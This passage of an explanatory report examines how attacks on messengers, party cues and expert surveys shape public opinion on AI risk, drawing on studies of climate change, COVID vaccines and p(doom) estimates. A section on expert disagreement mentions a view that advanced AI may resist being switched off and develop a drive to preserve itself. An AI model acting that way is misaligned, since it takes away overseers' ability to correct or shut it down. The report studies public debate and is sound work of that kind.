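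The jokes are weak evidence about public opinion. People who joke online about firebombing a house aren't a representative sample of the country, and those who found the attack appalling may have posted nothing. The jokers may also have been expressing dislike of rich executives, not worry about extinction. To find out whether the attack helped or hurt the cause, researchers would need at least a survey that was running at the time, and ideally an experiment that described the attack to some people and not to others.

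Organizations that warn about AI have acted as if hostile rhetoric hurts their cause. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him saying on a podcast that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the language.

### "Doomers", dark money and biased chatbots

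People who dismiss catastrophic AI risk often call those who warn about it "doomers". Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, called the movement a cult in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Transformer reports that he has also dismissed efforts to publicize the risks as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money".

These attacks may not be equally effective. Calling someone a "doomer" implies poor judgment, like calling a scientist sloppy, which did almost nothing in the experiments by Barnes and colleagues. "Dark money" is a charge about motives, like the conflict of interest that did as much damage as a flawed study in the same experiments. "Cult" is harder to classify because it suggests both bad judgment and loyalty to something other than the truth. It also makes the group sound strange, so jeer pressure might discourage onlookers from siding with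 it.

People who warn about AI also question their opponents' motives. Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, described the underlying problem to Transformer as "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives". Executives do profit from AI, so this charge is easier to support than most. But Barnes and colleagues suggest that a second attack on someone's integrity adds little if the first has already destroyed people's trust. AI leaders may have little trust left to lose. In a poll in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 67% of Americans distrusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say that AI won't cause widespread job losses.

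An attack can also claim that a source belongs to the other party. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effect of such a claim about ChatGPT. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up.

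Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw nothing about bias, and another quarter read a general warning that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to prevent it. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. One of these groups also read facts connecting Altman to that party and saw a photograph of him with one of its leaders. The researchers could use true facts for either party because Altman has donated to Joe Biden's reelection campaign and Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and has appeared in photographs with both Trump and the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

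| What people read first | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about bias | 1.20 |
| ChatGPT leans toward the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus Altman's links to that party | 0.86 |

The strongest version reduced persuasion by 28%, with a 95% interval of 16% to 40%. It also cut the share of people who abandoned their mistaken belief altogether from 34% to 22%. The general warning had no detectable effect. This resembles the experiments on scientists, in which people were swayed by the suggestion that a source was working against them, but not by the possibility that it was wrong.

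Participants who read the strongest version stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more with the chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison see this as a sign that participants were defending their own side. Even so, nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained.

The attack worked on both Democrats and Republicans, with no significant difference between them. But everyone in this experiment read that the chatbot favored the party they opposed, whereas a public attack can usually accuse it of favoring only one party. If a politician calls ChatGPT "woke", Republicans may discount what it tells them while Democrats don't. If the label had its full effect on Republicans and none on Democrats, a conversation that would otherwise have moved both parties by 1.20 points would move Republicans by only 0.86, opening a gap of 0.34 points, or more than 0.2 standard deviations.

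The same could happen to human experts who warn about AI, if enough people come to see them as belonging to one party. The size of the effect could be quite different, because the experiment was about economics and people may judge a person differently from a chatbot.

### Do attacks on companies unite people?

AI companies look like a safer target than a political party, because few voters identify with an AI company. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies and showed them unattributed statements by well-known figures. 44% of voters agreed with a statement by the Republican senator Josh Hawley that attacked AI for helping "to install a rich and powerful elite". Only 32% agreed with Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation, while 31% disagreed.

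Sixty percent agreed with the most popular statement, Pope Leo XIV's call for people who build AI to "cultivate moral discernment" and respect life. The statement didn't attack anyone, which shows that a message can be critical of AI and popular without being hostile. This doesn't prove that gentle messages work better, because the statements differ in much more than tone and it is hard to object to moral discernment.

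The survey also can't show whether Hawley's statement changed any minds, because it had no control group and people who agreed with the statement probably thought much the same before reading it. Leaving out the names removed the party cues that real attacks usually carry. A Democrat might like the statement less after learning that Hawley wrote it.

Toscano and Stone ran one experiment, which tested candidates rather than attacks. They randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI, and asked people whether these details made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Candidates of both parties gained support if they wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children. In strongly Republican states, Republican candidates lost support if they wanted to stop states from regulating AI. The institute has campaigned against that policy. Toscano and Stone advise taking people's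 predictions about their own votes "with a grain of salt". One pollster estimates that AI drove 1% of votes in November, which suggests this caution is right.

Figures from Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for Democrats, allow a rough comparison of targets. The table shows how many 2024 Harris and Trump voters chose each view over an alternative.

| View | Harris voters | Trump voters | Gap |
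|---|---|---|---|
| America is rigged for the elite | 88% | 41% | 47 points |
| Government should use price controls against unfair price rises by big corporations | 68% | 44% | 24 points |
| Tech companies should pay for the jobs AI eliminates | 64% | 46% | 18 points |
| Helping workers who lose jobs to AI matters more than incentives for tech companies | 67% | 50% | 17 points |

Trump voters split almost evenly on whether the country is rigged, but they favored making tech companies pay for lost jobs by 46% to 30%. Criticism of AI companies seems to divide voters less than criticism of the economic system. None of the questions attacked a party, so the table can't show how much more attacking one would divide them.

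*Polling as Propaganda*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes new technology, argues that the whole poll is misleading. It says the questions force a choice between workers and company profits, when productivity gains could benefit both. That is a fair criticism of the totals. In the question about helping workers, for example, the other option was for the government to let tech companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US", which few people would want to endorse.

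Slanted wording is a less convincing explanation for the small gaps between the parties, because Harris and Trump voters read the same words. Their answers to the question about a rigged country, which was also slanted, differed by 47 points.

ITIF also complains that Blue Rose buried its most balanced result, that 44% of Americans are optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% are pessimistic. That result is on the same slide as the more alarming figure that ITIF says the report led with, that 69% think AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful. The slide also shows that only 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, while 39% were pessimistic. Small changes in wording clearly change the answers a lot, so neither side can treat one of these numbers as what the public really thinks.

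ITIF's best-supported criticism is of the advertising script at the end of the report, which tells voters that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. ITIF says no credible research supports this, and the script names no source. Opponents can easily rebut a campaign that relies on such a number. Most of the experiments on attacks don't include a rebuttal, so they can't show how much of the effect would remain after one.

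The script was one example from experiments on more than 1,000 videos. Blue Rose concludes that populist messages about AI increase support for Democrats more than messages on other topics do. Unlike the poll questions, these experiments can measure persuasion, but they measure support for a party, not concern about AI. They also suggest that attacks on companies may not unite people. The script says the other side works "for the bots" and adds, "We work for you." When a Democratic candidate reads those lines, the attack on the companies is also an attack on Republicans, which gives Republican voters who distrust AI companies a reason to reject it.

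## When do party leaders split or unite the public?

When a Democratic candidate attacks AI companies, the candidate's party can change a voter's opinion even if the attack itself has no effect. *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship* (Coppock 2025) reanalyzed a set of party-cue experiments and confirmed that a party's support for a policy makes its own voters more favorable to the policy and opposing voters less so.

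Researchers disagree about why party cues influence opinion. Some think people use them as a shortcut. Few people will study a bill on who should pay when an AI system causes damage, but many know which party usually shares their values, so they can treat that party's position as a reasonable guess at what they would decide if they studied the bill. Others think cues trigger loyalty: people are reminded which group they belong to, so they defend its position and discount arguments against it, much as Kahan describes for climate change.

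Both accounts predict that a new issue will divide the public if party leaders take opposite sides. If cues are shortcuts, they should matter most while people know little and lose influence as people learn what a policy would do. If cues are signals of loyalty, learning more should weaken their influence much less, because people will use what they learn to defend their side. Leaders who endorse the same policy could unite the public on either account, but on the loyalty account they would have to do it before people came to see a position on the issue as a sign of party membership.

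The classic experiment fits both accounts. *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) describes a 2003 study in which Cohen had university students read about either a generous or a strict welfare policy. He told some students that 95% of House Democrats and only 10% of House Republicans supported the policy, and told others the reverse. Liberal students favored whichever policy Democrats supposedly backed, and conservative students did the same with Republicans, even when the policy clashed with their usual views on welfare.

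A tax experiment described on a London School of Economics blog (LSE 2019) separates the accounts better. Democrats would support either sales taxes or income taxes, depending on which their party backed, until they learned that sales taxes are regressive, meaning that they take a larger share of poor people's income. Party cues also had less influence on a policy whose ideological meaning was obvious from the start. Both results suggest that people lean on their party mainly when they can't tell how a policy would affect the things they care about.

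### How climate change became a party issue

Republican voters have become much more skeptical of climate science since the 1990s. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, trace much of this to Democratic politicians. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of public skepticism, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001, and used software to analyze news coverage from the same years. Changes in skepticism, including among Republicans, were associated with messages from party leaders, especially Democrats. Merkley and Stecula think Republicans became more skeptical because they learned from the news that Democrats cared about climate change.

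Robert Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina, has said that he dismissed climate change in the 1990s without looking into the science. All he knew was that "Al Gore was for it, and therefore I was against it." Gore was the Democratic vice president for most of that time.

Time-series evidence like this covers real news and real opinion, but it can't isolate a cause. Fourteen years of quarterly data contain only 56 measurements, and a lot else changed in that period. In 2009, for example, Congress was debating a major climate bill during a deep recession, so worries about jobs could have made people more skeptical just as Democrats were in the news talking about the climate. Politicians may also talk more about an issue because opinion on it is already shifting.

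Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited online, which they present as further evidence that the cues cause the skepticism. The experiment can isolate the effect of one cue, but it can't reproduce decades of public argument, and neither can the consensus experiments.

Many people instead blame the fossil fuel industry, which spent heavily on spreading doubt. Van Boven and colleagues note that ExxonMobil bought newspaper space for this purpose while its internal documents acknowledged the risks. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, an exchange on who is to blame for climate denial, Merkley and Stecula reply that there is "relatively little evidence" that the campaign directly reached or influenced the public in a meaningful way. The two explanations could both be right, because the industry could have influenced the public indirectly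 by persuading Republican politicians and commentators, whom Republican voters then followed.

Many American conservatives doubt both climate change and evolution. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that the amount of political news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their skepticism about climate change, but had no influence on their views of evolution. Distrust of scientists alone does little to explain this difference. Doubts about evolution have long had a source outside politics, in religion.

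The relationship was different in the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue. Politically attentive conservatives were then more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming, according to Tesler. In his comparison of countries, the United States was the only one where interest in politics significantly predicted both more skepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals. Other differences between people who follow politics and people who don't, such as education, are unlikely to fully explain these results, because they also exist in other countries and existed in the 1990s. Partisan sorting could still explain part of the change since the 1990s, if attentive people who doubted climate science later came to call themselves conservatives.

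His survey experiment suggests that Americans would be less skeptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that a growing consensus in Congress about evolution would not reduce doubts about evolution. Leaders seem to have the most influence over beliefs that people originally got from leaders.

### The same policy from either party

Doubt about the science is only part of the disagreement over climate policy. In surveys by Van Boven and colleagues, 70% of Republicans in 2014 and 63% in 2016 leaned toward believing in human-caused climate change and its dangers. To find out why so few Republican politicians supported action, the researchers ran an experiment with the 1,056 people in the 2014 survey.

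Each participant read about one of two plans to put a price on carbon emissions. Cap-and-trade, which Democrats had promoted, limits emissions and lets companies trade permits. A revenue-neutral carbon tax, which some conservatives preferred, taxes emissions and cuts other taxes by the same amount. Half the participants read that Democrats in the House had proposed the plan and Republicans opposed it, and the others read the reverse. The table shows average support on a scale from −3 to +3, with the two plans combined.

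| Who proposed the plan | Democratic voters | Republican voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 1.45 | −0.07 | 1.52 |
| Republicans | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

Democrats and Republicans almost agreed when the sponsor was a Republican, but the gap between them was about eight times as large when the sponsor was a Democrat. Switching from a Democratic to a Republican sponsor raised support among Republicans and lowered it among Democrats, so overall support hardly changed. In a public made up of equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, average support would be 0.69 for the Democratic proposal and 0.76 for the Republican one. The content of the plan affected the gap far less than the sponsor did, because both Democrats and Republicans slightly preferred the carbon tax.

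The sponsor also affected how many voters were willing to email their representative in support of the plan. When Democrats proposed it, 43% of Democratic voters and 22% of Republican voters were willing. When Republicans proposed it, 30% of each party's voters were.

The experiment had no version without party labels, so it can't show how much of the change came from following one's own party and how much from opposing the other. It also always set the parties against each other and never tested a joint proposal, which might have kept the Democrats' enthusiasm and gained the Republicans'.

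Most participants would probably be unhappy with these results, since 86% said a good citizen should give more weight to a policy's content than to the parties' positions. They underestimated how favorably other people would rate the opposing party's plan. They guessed that Republicans would rate a Democratic plan at −0.82, but Republicans were close to neutral. They guessed that Democrats would be about neutral on a Republican plan, but Democrats supported it.

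Mistakes like these can keep people quiet. Inglis, who later came to accept climate science and proposed a carbon tax, told the researchers about speaking to Republicans in Utah. Nobody asked a question, which he blamed on fear of being shouted at by a "loudmouth", but people told him privately that they agreed something had to be done. He had good reason to take such fears seriously, having lost his party's primary by a wide margin in 2010 after calling for action on the climate. Van Boven and colleagues recommend telling people how much agreement there really is, but they didn't test this, and correcting people's beliefs about public opinion hasn't reliably led them to do more about the climate.

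### Endorsing a vaccine

COVID-19 was a new issue that divided Democrats and Republicans within months rather than decades. In March 2020, 89% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans approved of canceling large gatherings, and similar shares approved of restricting travel. By the fall, only about half of Republicans still supported travel restrictions, while Democratic support remained higher. By then the presidential campaign was under way and the parties had taken different positions, but people had also lived through months of closures.

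Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, ran ten experiments with 85,191 respondents during the pandemic. In October 2020, they asked nearly 15,000 Americans whether they would take a free, safe and effective vaccine if one became available within weeks. Some read that a person or group had endorsed it. In the spring of 2021, when vaccines were available, the researchers tested a new list of endorsers on 7,249 people who hadn't had a dose. The table shows how four endorsements changed the share of people likely to get vaccinated.

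| Endorser | When | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Donald Trump | October 2020 | −9.2 points | −14 to −4 |
| Anthony Fauci, a government infectious disease expert | October 2020 | +5.5 points | +1 to +10 |
| President Joe Biden | Spring 2021 | −9.7 points | −17 to −3 |
| Former president Barack Obama | Spring 2021 | −10.9 points | −18 to −4 |

Trump's endorsement raised intentions to get vaccinated among strong Republicans but lowered them by more among Democrats. This looks like party loyalty, but people may also have used the endorsement to judge the vaccine. The question mentioned fast-track approval, and the survey took place a few weeks before an election, so a Democrat could have taken Trump's support as a sign that he had pushed regulators to approve the vaccine too early.

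Fauci's endorsement of the vaccine worked about equally well in both parties. Trump's endorsement alone had a negative average effect and split the parties, but both effects disappeared when he and Fauci endorsed the vaccine together. This suggests that an expert can make a politician's support less divisive. However, the researchers tested 15 endorsements without publishing a plan in advance, and the gain from Fauci's endorsement was barely statistically significant.

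In 2021, endorsements from Biden and Obama put unvaccinated people in both parties off the vaccine, including Democrats. Baxter-King and colleagues hadn't expected this. They suggest that Democrats who were still unvaccinated may have had little attachment to their party, or that any endorsement made people wonder what was wrong with the vaccine. Trump had no clear success with unvaccinated people either, although the Republicans among them had the most room for persuasion, with 45% likely to get vaccinated compared with 79% of the Democrats.

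Fauci's endorsement had also stopped working by then. Trump had strongly criticized him after losing the election, so Republicans may have started to see Fauci as a political opponent. If so, any expert whose advice depends on seeming neutral faces the same risk. However, the 2021 sample excluded everyone who had already had a dose, and that group must have included many of the people who trusted Fauci most.

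Official guidance worked better than endorsements. In June 2021, the researchers asked 30,857 people about a rule requiring only unvaccinated people to wear masks indoors. Adding "Following CDC recommendations" raised support by 6 points, from about 24%. In September, the same words raised support for universal masking by 1.5 points, from 68%. The effects were similar in both parties, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Facts about the virus and the vaccines either moved both parties by similar amounts or moved neither, though some of these experiments were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

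### Can an argument compete with a leader?

Vaccine endorsements came with little argument, so we can't learn from them what happens when a party leader's position conflicts with the evidence. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested this in September 2021 on more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for their own party's candidate, Trump or Biden, in 2020. Tappin and Rand describe the experiment in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*.

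Each participant gave opinions on 5 of 24 policies, such as the death penalty, foreign aid and tariffs on Chinese goods. Before giving each opinion, they read their leader's position, an argument against that position, both, or neither. For example, some Trump voters read that he supported using waterboarding on suspected terrorists. The argument against it cited a 2014 Senate report that found such methods rarely produced reliable intelligence.

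If loyalty stops people from thinking, the argument should have little effect on those who also read the leader's position. The table uses invented figures to illustrate this for waterboarding and to show what would happen instead if people weighed the argument and the leader's position separately.

| What Trump voters read | Support if both count | Support if the leader blocks the argument |
|---|---|---|
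| Neither | 60% | 60% |
| Argument against waterboarding | 54% | 54% |
| Trump's support for it | 66% | 66% |
| Both | 60% | 66% |

The real results resembled the middle column. Learning a leader's position moved people toward it, but the arguments moved them about as much as they would have if people hadn't learned that position. This was true across many issues and kinds of voter. Rand called the results "clear and unequivocal" (MIT Sloan, 2023). In *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, Brailey and Kelly (2024) reran the analysis and confirmed the main results, which also held up under several further checks.

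An argument can persuade people without changing overall opinion if a party leader moves them equally far the other way. In the invented example, the argument lowers support for waterboarding by 6 points whether or not people know Trump's position. Learning his position raises support by 6 points, so support among voters who read both stays at 60%. A campaign that sees no change in the polls could wrongly conclude that its argument had no effect, when support would have risen to 66% without it.

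The experiment may also understate leaders' influence. Participants learned the leaders' positions but not their reasons, whereas a real politician would have allies on television explaining why the argument is wrong. Those explanations could also persuade people, cancelling out more of the argument's effect. In addition, most of the issues were familiar, so leaders had less to teach people about them.

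Tappin and Mckay (2026) tested the shortcut theory more directly in two large experiments, reported in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*. The theory predicts that people will rely less on party cues if they know more about a policy, think harder about it, or both. Giving people information about the policy did weaken the influence of the cues, but thinking harder by itself did not. That makes sense if people follow their party because they lack facts, since thinking harder doesn't supply them. It also suggests that paying more attention may not be enough to stop voters from following their leaders.

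This result seems to conflict with the earlier one. The policy information in the 2026 experiments weakened the cues, but the arguments in the 2021 experiment didn't. If an argument has the same effect with and without a cue, it also leaves the cue's effect unchanged. In the table, Trump's support adds 6 points whether or not people see an argument.

The kind of information may explain the difference. A paragraph against torture gives people one more reason to oppose something they already understand. When a policy is unfamiliar, explaining what it does can tell people what they would otherwise infer from the cue, as the fact about sales taxes did for Democrats. On a new issue, then, describing a policy plainly might do more to keep the parties from splitting than arguing for it.

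The results don't rule out party loyalty. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* says that knowledge, "not just motivation", helps voters move beyond reflexive loyalty, which leaves some role for motivation. A Democrat who learns that a policy hurts poor people may also drop it out of loyalty, because she thinks a good Democrat should oppose it.

### People who break with their party

Party leaders' cues can affect both what voters think about policy and how they see each other. People expect members of the other party to disagree with them, so meeting one who agrees might improve their opinion of that party. This is hard to study with real conversations, because a Republican and a Democrat who agree about an issue may be unusual in other ways too.

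Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, avoided this problem by using an AI chatbot. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue they cared about, wrote their position on it, and discussed it with the chatbot for up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to present itself as a member of the participant's own party or the other party, and to agree or disagree with the participant.

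Before the conversation, participants rated their own party about 47 points more warmly than the other one. Talking to an opponent who agreed with them reduced this gap by 5.3 points more than talking to an ally who agreed, mostly because participants felt warmer toward the other party. It also reduced the perceived distance between the parties on the issue by about 10 points, or almost a fifth.

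Talking to an ally who disagreed reduced the gap in warmth by 3.1 points, but mostly because people liked their own party less, so it is debatable whether this was an improvement. Talking to an opponent who disagreed also seemed to reduce the gap, by 3.0 points, but that effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. The researchers suspect that the effect came partly from telling the chatbot to stay polite.

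Everyone had a conversation, so every figure here is a comparison with people who talked to an ally who agreed with them. If talking to an ally makes people more partisan, some of the apparent improvement reflects the comparison group becoming more partisan.

None of the conversations changed participants' views on the issue. When 82% of them answered a second survey at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared, except that people who had talked to a disagreeing ally still thought their own party was further from their view. Participants had also enjoyed the surprising conversations less than the predictable ones. A politician who breaks with their party might similarly win some short-lived goodwill from the other side, but a senator's vote is a much stronger signal than a chatbot's claim to be a Republican.

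### What makes cues strong or weak

Most experiments on party cues state a party's position in a clear, prominent sentence, but in a real news story it may be vague or buried under policy details. *The effect of real-news party cues* (Skytte, 2025) tested 70 real articles on 12,177 participants and found mostly modest effects. A single speech by a politician probably won't produce a large partisan gap, but modest effects could add up to one over decades of coverage, as may have happened with climate change.

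Cues also have less effect on issues people already care about, so leaders have more freedom on issues that voters rarely think about. In the two-wave survey described in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking*, party cues were less likely to change people's positions on issues they had rated as important, especially when the cue went against the party's usual ideology. Issue importance may also help explain why a cue about other people's opposition to the nuclear ban treaty lowered support in the United States but not in Japan.

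Party leaders lose some of their influence if their motives look bad. Robison, in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, told some participants that a party had taken its position because of lobbyists and campaign donors. In all three of his experiments, the party's supporters then followed it significantly less. The attacks on scientists' motives worked in a similar way, but attacking a party's motives weakens its influence over its own voters, so it could reduce polarization.

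Opposing party cues don't always polarize people. According to *Updating amidst Disagreement*, people who know their own party's position also take the other party's into account when they can answer on a continuous scale. For example, someone who learns that her party wants a $50 tax and the other party wants $10 might settle on $40. If the survey had only asked whether she supported the tax, she would have said yes, and her answer would not have shown the other party's influence.

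There is less evidence on how leaders can unite the public than on how they divide it. None of the 15 vaccine endorsements came jointly from politicians of both parties. The climate studies suggest that a policy gains most from the support of leaders whose own party's voters doubt it, since Republican sponsorship nearly closed the gap in support between the two parties' voters. But it did so partly by lowering support among Democrats, and Trump's vaccine endorsement had no measurable effect on unvaccinated people in 2021.

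Timing may explain that failure. Most of the people still unvaccinated that spring had heard a year of argument about the virus. Attentive conservatives in the 1990s and Republicans in March 2020 were still open to what scientists and officials recommended, and their leaders could have backed it at little political risk. A leader who waits until the party's voters have made up their minds has to persuade them to change sides, and may lose the next primary for trying, as Inglis did.

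## Is there an expert consensus on AI catastrophe to communicate?

Expert opinion on AI risk is harder to establish today than expert opinion on climate change was in the 1990s, partly because the best-known numbers in the AI debate don't measure agreement. The 10% or 20% that AI insiders quote, which they call p(doom), is one person's guess at the probability of disaster, whereas the 97% in climate messages is the share of scientists who hold a view.

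These guesses alarmed a much wider public in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher published a resignation post, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Someone used to hearing that 97% of scientists agree might take a 10% estimate to mean that few experts are worried. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some insiders use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilization, and that nobody has a scientific way to work out the odds.

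### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026. The institute's panel includes economists, policy researchers and industry leaders as well as AI scientists, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The table shows the experts' median estimates of the probability that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

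| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts' disagreement about the danger may therefore stem partly from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The definition also excludes a permanent loss of human control that kills few people, so these figures cover only part of the catastrophic risk from AI.

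The panel thought smaller disasters were far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, while the median member of the public gave 35%. Experts could therefore tell people something they don't already believe about this risk.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Asked directly how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median researcher said 5%. The mean was 16.2% because some gave very high estimates. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, as Kauk (2026) points out in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

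Kauk asked 241 AI language models the same question, and their estimates were much closer together, with a median of 10%. The models learned from much of the same human writing, so a campaign would be wrong to present their estimates as agreement among 241 experts.

Grace and colleagues also asked how likely "extremely bad" long-run outcomes were, with extinction as the example. The median estimate was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. AI has advanced a lot since 2023, so even those answers may no longer reflect what researchers think.

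These median estimates are also less precise than they look. One random group estimated the risk of extinction from AI for any reason, and its median was 5%. Another estimated the risk of extinction because humans can't control AI, and its median was 10%. The second risk is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. The groups didn't differ much, since 47% of the first and 51% of the second gave at least a 10% chance. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a few more choosing 10% was enough to double the median. A message saying that the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 10% would depend on that small difference.

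*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) argues that asking researchers for a probability of catastrophe treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey's questions presuppose an existential risk. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that each respondent answered two of four differently worded questions, and that the answers were similar.

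That is a decent answer to the worry about wording, but it doesn't show that AI researchers can forecast. Grace and colleagues say that the researchers may lack this skill. They cite a 2022 study in which the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

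In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked 4,260 AI researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named problems with aligning or controlling AI. Even the most common worry, malicious use, came from only 11%. People who dismiss existential risk could truthfully quote the 3%, but it would mislead most listeners, because a researcher who is most worried about fraud may still think extinction is a serious possibility.

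In the same survey, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, which is also compatible with the estimates of extinction risk. In the 2023 survey, 48% of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

### Why do they disagree?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in AI and found two clusters of belief. Some see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others see advanced AI as an agent that people may not be able to control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

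The camps overlap more than this suggests. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. That is a reasonable position for someone who thinks the danger is real but that claims of imminent human extinction are exaggerated.

The least worried experts also knew the least about research on AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying switched on and gaining resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Field concludes that safety advocates should explain such concepts better. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about them, so teaching the concepts might not change many minds.

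Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and he recruited some participants through an AI safety fellowship. But safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, so even if all of them agreed that researchers should be concerned, about three-quarters of the others must have agreed too. The larger uncertainty is whether people who didn't answer his email care less about the subject.

### Which claims could carry a high percentage?

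A consensus message about AI could be that the risk deserves priority, that its probability exceeds some level, or that a particular policy is right. Researchers support some of these claims much more than others.

| Kind of claim | What researchers were asked about | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (2025) | 77% |
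| Priority | Society should give AI safety research more priority (2023) | 70% |
| Probability | Extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, are at least 5% likely (2023) | 58% |
| Probability | Extinction or a similar outcome is at least 10% likely (2023) | 38% to 51%, depending on the question |
| Policy | Slower progress would make them most optimistic (2023) | 35% |

A campaign could truthfully cite a high percentage only for the two claims about priority, and neither figure is close to 97%. The 70%, up from 49% in 2016, is safer to cite than the 77%, which comes from Field's small sample. But the survey behind the 70% defined safety research as work to reduce any risk from AI, so a campaign can say that seven in ten AI researchers want more safety research, but not that seven in ten fear extinction.

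Telling people that 70% of AI researchers want more safety work could also lower their estimates of agreement, if they already assume the share is 80%. The 63% message in Kerr and Wilson's experiment had this effect on students' estimates of agreement on climate change.

Researchers were split in 2023 on the pace of AI progress, with 35% most optimistic about slower progress, 39% about faster progress and 27% about the current speed. Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys don't measure the change exactly, because someone can think a slower pace would be better for humanity without favoring a policy to bring it about.

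Experts can also agree that something is wrong without agreeing on a remedy. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, most thought that AI governance was failing, but they split almost evenly on whether a few actors or dozens would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. Rules that could work for a handful of companies might be useless against dozens of states and private groups.

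### What a list of signatures can show

Public statements often serve as consensus messages when no suitable poll exists. The best known is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023 with the signatures of many prominent AI scientists. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability and proposes no policy, which probably made it easier for people with quite different views to sign.

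*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter with 1,171 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, warns that AI research may soon be automated and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing that progress, but they don't ask for a slowdown now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives signed the letter. The signatories include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic.

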